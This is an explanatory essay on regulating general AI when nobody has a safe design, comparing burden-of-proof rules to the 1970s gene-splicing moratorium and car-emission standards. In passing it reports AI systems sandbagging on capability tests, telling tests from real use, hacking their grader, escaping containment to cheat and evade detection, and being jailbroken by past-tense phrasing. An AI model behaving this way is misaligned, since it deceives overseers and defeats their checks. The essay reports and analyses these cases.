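# Advocating AI safety regulation when no safe general AI design is yet known

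## The policy problem when nobody can specify a safe general AI

General AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the literature, is AI that can do most of the cognitive work people can do, at least as well as they can. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build both, and researchers, legislators and some of these companies have proposed rules to prevent the attempt from causing a catastrophe.

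Most of these proposals face the same difficulty, which is that nobody can yet describe a general AI and show that it would be safe. Lawmakers would like to permit safe development and forbid unsafe development, as they do with drugs and aircraft, but they have no safe design to use as a standard. Depending on its wording, a rule may forbid all general AI development or none of it.

In arguments over such rules, a *safe design* is a specified way of building a system, with enough evidence to show that it will not cause catastrophic harm. A design that happens to be harmless does not count until somebody can show that it is. The *burden of proof* determines who loses when nobody can show that a design is safe or that it is unsafe. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. A criminal court puts the burden on the prosecution and sets a high standard, while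 a civil court usually asks only which side's account is more likely.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says "we don't know how to make AI safe" could mean that nobody has a safe design, that nobody has a method for verifying one, or that no safe design can exist. Each claim supports a different law. If no safe design can exist, a permanent ban is sensible, and money spent looking for a design is wasted. If nobody has one yet, a ban could end when somebody finds one. If nobody can verify a design, a laboratory might already be running a safe system without being able to prove it is safe, so better tests would be more useful than better designs.

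Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, has argued that nobody has a safe design for general AI. His *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) called it a "simple and indisputable fact" that nobody currently knows how to make an AGI behave morally, or even as its developers intend. He wrote that people who told him not to worry could not offer a method for demonstrably controlling even the systems of the day. He did not say that such a method could never exist, and he called for a massive collective effort to find one. In November 2026, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reported that he wants companies, governments and laboratory staff to stop developing ever more capable systems, while LawZero, the nonprofit whose research he directs, tries to build AI that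 is trustworthy by design.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it is possible to build AI safely, with risks that are very small though never zero, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Bengio's statement is compatible with the possibility that a safe design can exist.

People who doubt that a general AI can be made safe have mostly pointed to the limits of what can be proved. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Joshua Fox, then an associate of the Singularity Institute, reviewed their arguments in the 2012 paper *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. The paper set the field the problem of designing a safety mechanism that still works after an AI has redesigned itself thousands of times. Some writers thought this was impossible,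 and some thought that even a correct solution could not be proved correct. Errors multiply as a system grows more complex, and a single bug would invalidate the guarantee of safety. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that it is sound, which may prevent an AI from proving that its own successor is safe.

These are serious obstacles to a mathematical guarantee, but they are a weaker argument that no safe system can exist. Nobody has a mathematical proof that an airliner will stay in the air, and regulators certify airliners on other evidence.

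### The evidence that nobody has a safe design

The broadest review, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and made no policy recommendations. It found that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. AI has no equivalent of the numerical reliability thresholds that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet.

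Part of the reason is that developers choose a mathematical objective and let training find a model that scores well on it, rather than writing the behaviour line by line. The objective captures only part of what they want. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. In another, training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. Inspecting the finished model does not reliably show what it has learned, because the available techniques rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead.

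Testing is the remaining option, but tests can miss dangerous behavior. When researchers tuned language models to sound warm, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests hardly differed from those of more reliable models. Safety training that blocks a harmful request can fail when the user puts the request in the past tense. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities when their prompts included a warning that a high score would bring restrictions, a behavior researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues note that the risk is not necessarily low just because testers find none.

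Events later in 2026 supported the same conclusion. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to break into the program that graded their work. OpenAI is one of the world's leading AI developers, and its methods did not prevent this. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published that September, describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection.

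None of this shows that catastrophe is likely. Experts disagree widely about whether AI could escape human control. Some think it will never have the necessary abilities. Others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time, which in effect assumes that good monitoring will turn out to be the safe design. Much of the worrying evidence also comes from experiments whose results may not carry over to ordinary use. But no developer today could demonstrate that a general AI is safe, and that alone creates a problem for regulation.

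### Why a ban on unsafe AI is incomplete

Suppose a law bans the development of unsafe general AI. A company's new model has passed the company's own tests, but the company cannot show that the model is safe, and for much the same reasons an inspector cannot show that it is dangerous. The law does not say who has the burden of proof. Every general AI project is currently in this position, so the outcome of every case would depend on who has that burden.

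Where no law applies, companies decide which risks are acceptable. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate a developer's judgement, before release, that a risk is acceptable. In practice, the burden of proof therefore falls on whoever objects. Developers have sometimes taken on this burden themselves. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This precaution was voluntary and addressed only one kind of harm.

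Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of proposed systems are safe, and that a regulator's test passes 90% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 systems, 18 of the 20 safe ones and 16 of the 80 unsafe ones pass. A system that passes therefore has an 18 in 34 chance of being safe, or 53%. Of the 66 that fail, 64 are unsafe, or 97%.

The test is informative, since a pass raises the probability of safety from 20% to 53% and a failure lowers it to 3%. But neither result meets a 99% standard of proof. Under that standard, the regulator would have to refuse every system if developers must prove safety, and could stop none if regulators must prove danger, because even a failure raises the probability of danger only to 97%.

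| Rule (invented example) | Safe systems allowed, of 20 | Unsafe systems allowed, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer must prove safety to 99% | 0 | 0 |
| Regulator must prove danger to 99% | 20 | 80 |
| Either one must show "more likely than not" | 18 | 16 |

In the last row, where the standard is "more likely than not", the 34 systems that pass go ahead and the rest do not, no matter who carries the burden of proof. The burden matters when the standard is high and the evidence is weak, as they are with general AI.

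One reason to require 99% confidence that a system is safe is the size of the possible harm. Suppose a safe system brings a benefit *B* and an unsafe one does a harm *H*. If *p* is the probability that the system is safe, approval is worth it on average only when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *H*/(*H* + *B*). A harm 99 times as large as the benefit gives a threshold of 99%. Bengio reasons in roughly this way when he asks for very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. He argues that doubling life expectancy is not worth much if it comes with a real chance of everybody dying. Someone who rates the harm lower or the benefit higher will want a lower threshold, and testing can't settle that part of the disagreement.

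In the example, the duty to prove safety amounts to a ban, as critics say of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's licensing proposal. Better evidence would change the result. A system that passed four independent tests of this quality would have a 99% chance of being safe, and about 13 of the 20 safe systems would pass all four. These figures assume the tests are independent, but a model that can recognise one test as a test can probably recognise the next three, and models now commonly distinguish test settings from real use.

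The example also assumes that the regulator knows what share of proposed systems are safe, which no real regulator does. If that share is 1% rather than 20%, a system that passes has only a 4% chance of being safe. If no safe design exists, every pass is a mistake. Two regulators who trust the test equally can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same result if they assume different shares.

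### Capability restriction, licensing and sequencing

Proposals for filling the gap fall into three families. A *capability restriction* forbids systems above a stated level of ability or computing power, whether or not anyone has shown them to be unsafe. The regulator doesn't have to judge safety, so it can enforce the ban even though no safe design is known, but the ban covers harmless systems as well as dangerous ones. The regulator also needs some measure of ability. The usual stand-in is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This measure is becoming less reliable because developers now improve results by letting a trained model compute for longer on each answer, which a limit on training compute doesn't restrict.

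*Licensing* forbids building or releasing a system until an authority has approved it. The authority therefore has to judge safety, and the scheme depends on what it will accept. It could now require, for example, a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular context. But it would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues report that setting such thresholds remains difficult, especially for risks to society at large.

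A *sequencing* rule sets the order or pace of development by requiring developers to finish a safety step before they begin the next capability step. Amodei's September 2026 call to slow the growth of capabilities, so that risk prevention and outside evaluators can keep up, is a proposal of this kind. Such a rule doesn't require a complete safe design in advance, but someone must still judge whether the latest step was good enough, so the verification problem recurs at each step on a smaller scale.

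Any of these rules can include a release condition, which is the event or evidence that would end a prohibition or pause. For a ban on general AI, the natural condition is a safe design, which researchers are trying to develop in programmes such as Guaranteed Safe AI and Scientist AI. A ban without a release condition treats the lack of a known safe design as proof that none is possible.

### The Collingridge dilemma

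Regulators must also decide when to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described why this is difficult. While a technology is young, society can control it easily but knows too little about its effects to control it well. By the time the effects are clear, people and industries depend on the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive.

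Bengio and colleagues describe nearly the same bind for AI, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The dilemma is worse because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. People are also becoming more dependent on AI. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week.

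Amodei explains why early control is ill-informed. When people first proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive to any significant degree, and studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he regarded current models as a rich source of insight into what can go wrong, and thought that another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. The same essay also shows the drawback of having waited, since AI had by then begun to help build the next generation of AI, and progress had become drastically faster since roughly that summer.

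In 2012, Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, two researchers who wanted to build general AI, suggested that regulation might need an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that makes the prospect of general AI obvious to the public and to policymakers. But full human-level AI might then follow quickly, while arms-control treaties take much longer to negotiate. Bengio argued in 2024 that it is a mistake to wait until general AI exists before regulating it, because nobody knows when it will arrive, and laws and treaties take years if not decades.

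Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, which is an argument for early rules that include a condition for lifting them. A legislature can repeal a pause that proves needless, though the delay will have harmed patients waiting for a cure, but nobody can reverse a catastrophe. The weakness of this argument is that legislatures do not always repeal rules that have outlived their purpose.

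### The debate of 2010 to 2015

Researchers proposed versions of all three families when general AI was still a remote prospect. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted research review boards, modeled on the boards that vet medical experiments at universities. A panel of AI experts would read each research proposal and decide whether it concerned narrow AI, such as mail sorting or spellchecking, or might lead to general AI. Research that might lead to general AI would face restrictions ranging from supervision to funding limits to a complete ban. Work on safety measures would be encouraged, provided its risks were not out of proportion to its benefits.

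Such a board sorts projects by how general they are, so it can begin work without knowing what a safe design looks like. But it is hard to decide which projects count as general. Goertzel and Pitt pointed out that no clear line separates narrow from general AI and that attempts to establish one had failed. A modern chatbot sorts mail, checks spelling and writes software, so a strict board would put most of today's industry in the restricted class. It was also unclear how a project could leave that class. Yampolskiy and Fox preferred a mathematical proof of safety but conceded that the state of the art could not provide one.

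Other plans for review differed mainly in who had to prove what. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field's ideas, describes two. The American judge Richard Posner suggested a federal board that would forbid any project it found to pose an undue risk to human survival. A legal scholar named Wilson proposed a treaty requiring states to regulate research, or even prohibit it for a time, once a body of experts agreed that there was a "reasonable level of concern". Both plans require experts to make a finding before any work stops. If nobody can assess a system either way, Posner's board would probably have to let the work go on, while Wilson's experts could find a reasonable level of concern because of that uncertainty.

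According to *Regulation and AI Risk*, by Kaj_Sotala, Niremetal and John_Maxwell, the law professor John McGinnis argued in 2010 that government should fund projects to make general AI safe instead of trying to regulate it. He said that regulation would have to be global to work, that countries might race each other, and that cheating would be hard to detect because AI research can be done in a garage, while nuclear weapons need a large infrastructure. Kaushal and Nolan added in 2015 that rules would give a speed advantage to any project willing to evade them. They also preferred public funding, possibly an "AI Manhattan Project", for projects that met set criteria.

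The idea that AI could be built in a garage has held up poorly. Training a state-of-the-art model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the figure has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Scherer was closer to right in 2015, when he argued that the growing role of governments and large corporations could make AI research possible to regulate. The worry about racing has held up better, since governments increasingly treat AI as a strategic asset. But McGinnis's remedy has a gap, because a grant to a careful laboratory does not stop a careless one from finishing first. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that nearly all general AIs must be safe, or something must prevent the others from doing great harm.

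Funding and review boards could also support what the survey calls differential progress, an early form of sequencing. The aim is to speed up work on safety and hold back work on capability, so that safe superhuman AI comes before any other kind. Sotala and Yampolskiy saw that nobody knew which work would advance safety and which would advance capability. One could argue that building general AI is dangerous until researchers know which designs are safe, or that they should build it at once, while the tools are primitive enough to keep progress slow.

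Sotala and Yampolskiy were "generally supportive" of regulation, because many technologies have come under international regulation and because an arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes, but they could not say which approach would work best. They did not consider relinquishment, the abandonment of research that could lead to general AI, to be viable. They thought it had the same problems as regulation to a greater extent, and they knew of no general, multi-use technology that humanity had given up for good. Supporters of relinquishment had cited Western countries' abandonment of the pesticide DDT and of ozone-damaging CFCs. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that those had reasonable substitutes and that general AI probably has none.

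The survey also puts limits on hardware, the earliest form of capability restriction, under this heading. Berglas proposed outlawing more powerful processors and destroying existing ones, but later told the authors that he no longer thought this could work. Branwen made the more lasting observation that advanced chips come from a few expensive factories, which are easy to find and therefore to regulate.

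The case against relinquishment is strongest when the technology would be given up permanently. The survey mentions a proposal by Weng and colleagues for a ban that could be lifted once somebody had worked out how to handle conflicts between human and machine values. The lack of any precedent for permanent abandonment is a poor argument against such a temporary ban.

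## Two precedents outside AI: gene splicing and car emissions in the 1970s

In the United States in the 1970s, biologists stopped some gene-splicing experiments before anyone knew whether they were dangerous, and Congress ordered carmakers to meet an emissions standard that no production car could meet. Both cases are closer to the problem with general AI than aviation and nuclear power, which advocates of AI licensing often cite. In those two fields, regulators approve designs that engineers already know how to assess.

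### The gene-splicing moratorium

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) explains that a researcher cuts open a small loop of bacterial DNA, adds a piece of DNA from another organism and puts the loop back into a bacterium. The bacterium then copies the added piece every time it divides. Researchers usually used *E. coli*. Some strains live in the human gut and exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease, so biologists worried that a spliced organism might escape from a laboratory and spread.

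On 26 July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, published an open letter in *Science* asking scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The committee admitted that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would be delayed or might never happen. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

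The letter asked scientists to wait until somebody had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate methods for preventing the molecules from spreading. The second condition ended the pause. In February 1975, seven months after the letter, 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that the hazards had proved extremely difficult to evaluate. The participants nevertheless agreed that most of the work should go ahead behind barriers strong enough to match the estimated risk. They kept a short list of experiments that they thought too dangerous for any containment then available. Most of the research therefore resumed without anyone having shown that it was safe.

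### Graded containment

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines. It released them in June 1976 and noted that they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations (NIH, 1976). *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Singer, 1977) described how the guidelines worked.

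Physical containment had four levels. P1 was ordinary good laboratory practice, and P4 was an isolated facility in which scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment relied on organisms that could barely survive outside a laboratory. EK1 meant K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that appeared to be harmless. EK2 meant a version that researchers had weakened further and tested in the laboratory, and EK3 meant one that had also passed tests in animals. Every experiment needed a level of both physical and biological containment, so that one might hold if the other failed. The table gives some of the requirements for "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers spliced in random fragments from an organism's whole genome.

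| Source of the added DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants that are neither toxic nor diseased | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

The ranking was educated guesswork. Primate DNA came first because it seemed most likely to carry viruses that infect people or genes that would harm them. A researcher who isolated a single fragment to 99% purity and had evidence that it contained no harmful genes could go down one level on either scale. Six kinds of experiment remained prohibited, including splicing in genes for potent toxins such as botulinum and releasing any spliced organism into the environment.

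As of January 1977, nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so shotgun experiments with primate DNA could take place only in the few existing P4 facilities. Graded rules can effectively ban an activity they formally permit if the safeguard they require does not exist yet. An AI rule that allowed more capable models under sufficiently strong controls could have the same effect.

### How the NIH relaxed the rules

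The NIH meant to start with strict rules and relax them as evidence arrived. The evidence arrived quickly. In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. But the NIH did not issue revised guidelines until December 1978.

In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson, then director of the NIH, wrote that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months but then stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. He partly blamed the NIH for not including a procedure for changing them. He also thought the molecular biologists who wrote the rules should have consulted specialists in infection, who knew how unlikely E. coli K-12 was to cause an epidemic. The revision then had to get through two public hearings and a long review by government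 lawyers.

The 1978 version lowered many containment levels, exempted the least worrying experiments and included a procedure for amendments, which the NIH then used about every three months. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, lists the main steps. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the requirements for some work with the K-12 strain, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain, which about 80% of all recombinant DNA studies used. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed in 1981 that the remaining rules become a voluntary code. In February 1982 the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the rules mandatory for institutions that took NIH money.

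By 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant organisms, and Talbot reported that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. The moratorium may still have been a reasonable precaution, because the people who wrote the letter had almost no data in 1974. The later delay is harder to defend. Fredrickson allowed that people might one day regard the whole affair as a "social aberration", but he still thought that scientists facing an uncertain risk should begin with caution.

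### A standard that no production car could meet

Technology-forcing regulation sets a standard that existing technology cannot meet, gives a deadline, and leaves companies to find a way. The US Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 are probably the best-known example. They required cars from the 1975 model year onwards to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than the limits for 1970 models allowed. Congress did not specify a device. Companies could develop one or license somebody else's (Equitable Growth, 2016).

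Congress had reasons to think that the carmakers could do better. Judge Leventhal (1973), in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, recounted that earlier federal law had tied emission limits to what was already feasible, and that the technology had developed haltingly. In 1969 the Justice Department had sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls. By the late 1950s, an inventor named Houdry had already made a rudimentary catalytic converter, which uses a chemical catalyst to clean exhaust, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*.

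The car industry predicted that the bill would be disastrous. The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, a collection of such warnings, quotes the Ford executive Lee Iacocca as saying that the bill could stop car production and threatened the entire American economy.

Congress did provide what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". A manufacturer could ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the 1975 standards for one year. The company had to establish that effective technology was not available, and the EPA had to find that the company had tried in good faith and that a suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare. The National Academy of Sciences was to study separately whether the technology was available, and the EPA could not grant a suspension if that study or other information indicated that it was. The burden of proof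 was on the carmakers, so the standards would stand if the evidence was unclear.

### International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus

Five manufacturers applied for the suspension in the spring of 1972. The EPA had data on 500 test vehicles. Only one had met the limits of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, and none had run for the 50,000 miles over which a car had to comply. The National Academy had concluded that the necessary technology was "not available at this time", though it thought the larger manufacturers might succeed under certain conditions, such as fuel with very little lead. The EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, adjusted the test results for lead in the fuel, wear on the catalyst and several other factors. He concluded that the companies could probably comply, and refused all five applications in May 1972.

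Four of the companies went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which decided the case in February 1973. They argued that "available" technology meant technology that existed when they applied. Judge Leventhal rejected this because manufacturers could keep improving their systems during the roughly two years it took to prepare for production. He ruled that the EPA could predict progress, as long as its predictions were reasonable.

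However, the court was not satisfied with the EPA's predictions. According to LexPlug's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, an agency that refuses a suspension based on a forecast must give a reasoned explanation of why its method is reliable. This matters most when the agency departs from the findings of experts, or when a wrong refusal would do more harm than a wrong suspension. The judges sent the matter back to the EPA rather than ordering the suspension themselves, according to ELR's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*. Ruckelshaus granted the extra year that April and set interim standards.

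The ruling changed who would lose when the evidence was unclear. Congress had put the burden of proof on the carmakers, but once they had shown that hundreds of test cars failed the emissions standard, the EPA needed more than a plausible forecast to refuse them a delay.

Carmakers introduced a catalytic converter for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in 1975, and a "three-way" version that also dealt with nitrogen oxides in 1981, according to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). Because lead ruins the catalyst, the EPA introduced rules in 1974 requiring unleaded petrol for new cars with converters, as *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* recounts. In *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, MECA, the trade association for makers of emission controls, credits the law with forcing this progress. It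 also acknowledges that carmakers had met only the interim standards by the mid-1970s, and that Congress and the EPA both postponed the final ones. Iacocca's prediction never had a fair test, because the government never enforced the original deadline.

### Measuring the hazard

The car case is a poor guide to general AI in one basic respect, because everyone involved agreed on what a clean car was. The EPA had published a test that measured emissions in grams per mile, and the lawsuit was about whether companies could meet the limit in time. Nobody can write the equivalent of 3.4 grams per mile for a general AI. If a legislature demanded a 90% cut in the risk of catastrophe, companies would work on whatever inspectors could check rather than reducing the risk itself.

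In 1970, Congress could also look at Houdry's catalytic converter, but nobody has a rudimentary safe design for general AI that a deadline might push into mass production.

Still, carmakers left a useful invention unused for more than a decade and took it seriously only when their sales depended on it. If AI developers neglect some safety measures because customers will not pay for them, a deadline could help with the ones that somebody can measure, likely including protection of a model against theft. A deadline is much less promising for addressing whether a model would turn against its users.

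Gene splicing is the closer match to AI because in 1974 nobody could measure its hazard either. The NIH conceded in its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) that its confidence in the guidelines rested essentially on the judgment of scientists. Biologists could, however, measure containment. When the added DNA was carried by a virus that infects bacteria, the EK2 level in a later edition of the guidelines, *Appendix I*, allowed no more than one virus particle in 100 million to perpetuate that DNA under conditions that imitated nature. An AI developer could try to set a similar limit on escapes from a sealed computer system. But AI models have searched for gaps in their containment and behaved differently because they were in a test, which bacteria do not do.

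The way the NIH lifted its restrictions is also hard to copy. K-12 was the same organism in 1981 as in 1974, so researchers could study it once and apply the result to most of the field. AI developers replace their models every few months with more capable ones, and showing that one model is harmless is weak evidence that the next one will be. Biologists also paused before anyone had seen a dangerous recombinant organism, and they never found one, whereas AI systems have already deceived people and broken out of their test environments. That makes the argument for a pause stronger than it was in 1974, and means restrictions are less likely to be lifted early.

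### Surviving a failed trial

Hundreds of the EPA's test cars failed, and the only consequence was more work for some engineers. Technology-forcing regulation depends on this kind of trial and error. AI developers can also use trial and error as long as their failures are small, as they have been so far. But if a general AI could copy itself and resist shutdown, people might not be able to try again after a failure.

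A spliced bacterium could also have multiplied after an escape, which is why the biologists were so careful. But they had some reason to expect it to die out, since foreign genes usually slow an organism's growth. The NIH gave the example of a new strain that makes up 90% of a population but grows 10% more slowly than its natural rival. It would shrink to one part in a million in about 200 generations. The exceptions were genes that help a microbe survive, such as those for antibiotic resistance, and the guidelines forbade some of the most worrying transfers of such genes. An escaped AI's added abilities would not handicap it in this way, and skill at programming or persuasion would probably help it stay out of human control.

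The Asilomar participants wanted researchers to begin with weakened organisms, and they put off any experiment that used more than ten litres of culture to make something harmful. The closest equivalent for AI is to study weaker models in closed environments before building stronger ones, as sequencing proposals recommend. Weakened *E. coli* still copies genes well, so biologists lost little by starting with it. But a weak AI model may not show the behaviour researchers need to understand, which is why Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have taught them little.

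### Products already on sale and the cost of delay

Dealers went on selling ordinary cars while engineers worked on the 1975 models, and biologists whose experiments were not deferred continued their work. AI regulation could work the same way, since a limit on more capable models need not take existing ones away from the hundreds of millions of people who use them. But carmakers worked on the problem because, after a set date, they could not sell new cars that failed the test. An AI company that could sell its existing models indefinitely would have less incentive to look for a safe design, though it would still need one to sell more capable models.

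The court decided the car case by comparing the harm of delaying the emissions standards with the harm of enforcing them too soon. Leventhal began his opinion by noting that about 28% of the nonfarm workforce made its living from the car industry and its products. Refusing a suspension that the companies really needed could have done enormous damage, while granting an unnecessary one would have meant another year of dirtier exhaust. With general AI, the larger harm may well come from wrongly approving a system. If a wrong approval could cause a catastrophe and a wrong refusal would only postpone some benefits, the court's reasoning favours putting the burden of proof on the developer. Someone who weighs the two harms differently could use the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion.

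Several members of Berg's committee were doing gene-splicing research themselves, so the pause they asked of their colleagues also held up their own work. The government could then enforce the guidelines by withholding grants. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, and a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. Even in the 1970s the rules did not bind private industry. Talbot counted 16 bills on recombinant DNA in Congress in 1977, and none of them reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Most companies complied voluntarily, but they had far less at stake than AI developers have now.

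Fredrickson wrote that by the spring of 1976 the voluntary agreements scientists had made at Asilomar were weakening, which was partly why he issued the guidelines before the environmental review was finished. If academic biologists with no products to sell were starting to abandon an agreement after little more than a year, enforceable rules would need to replace a voluntary pause among competing AI companies at least as quickly.

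## Prohibition until safety is agreed: the 2025 superintelligence statement and compute ceilings

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. This was the pause that Amodei thought pointless. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols that made systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories wanted governments to force the laboratories to stop if they would not do so themselves. No major laboratory stopped and no government intervened.

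The letter set a minimum length for the pause but was vague about what should end it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, sets conditions instead of a length. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. By superintelligence they mean AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

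More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. They include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

### Who would certify a consensus

The statement puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build superintelligence, because the prohibition continues for as long as scientists disagree. The standard of proof is less clear. It depends on opinion rather than a probability, and nobody is responsible for deciding when it has been met.

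The wording also requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, which is a stricter condition than agreeing that it can be. A researcher who trusted a design but expected a hurried company to cut corners could honestly withhold agreement.

Researchers are far from a consensus on safety. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The panel behind the International AI Safety Report is probably the closest thing to a certifying body, but its experts make no policy recommendations. A government that relied on their judgment to lift a ban would be giving them a decision they have so far avoided.

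Public support is only slightly easier to measure. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, reports that the institute's own polling found 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, has said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That figure probably comes from subtracting the 5% from 100%, which would count everyone without an opinion as an opponent. A legislature would need to set the poll question and the required level of support in advance, or both sides could cite the same poll in their favor.

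People who have drafted treaties along these lines give the decision to a named body:

| Proposal | Who could lift the limit | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty (2023) | A new international agency | "Compelling evidence" that the agency can build and deploy superintelligence safely |
| Aguirre's plan (2025) | An international agency, in agreement with member states | Something like provable safety guarantees |
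| The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty (2025) | The United States and China, each with a veto | Possibly a years-long record of solved alignment problems, an established consensus on methods, and controls on misuse |

Each choice has a drawback. Miotti's agency would research the most powerful AI itself, so it would be judging its own work. Aguirre's suggested standard is so high, given the obstacles to mathematical proof, that the limit might never go up. If two governments each have a veto, either could keep the ban in place for reasons unrelated to safety.

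It is unclear whether scientists could reach a consensus about systems that nobody is allowed to build. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, raised this problem in a late 2025 debate with Tegmark, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* reproduces. Ball said that nobody can establish by speculation whether superintelligence is safe, and that researchers would have to build at least large parts of it and test them in a constrained setting. Under a ban, only a specially approved group could do that, and Ball thought that a group with a monopoly on such technology might itself be dangerous.

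The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has the same problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would lift restrictions after researchers had built up a long record of success. But Scher and colleagues also think the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. A record built up under a ban would cover the easier problems, so anyone who accepts their account of the danger has a reason to distrust the record.

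The proposed treaty would let its technical body authorise supervised training runs above its compute ceiling for safety evaluations. Researchers could then study slightly more capable systems one at a time and stop when something went wrong. This is a more believable route to consensus on safety than theory alone, but it turns the prohibition into a rule about the order in which systems are developed and tested.

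### Counting operations instead of judging safety

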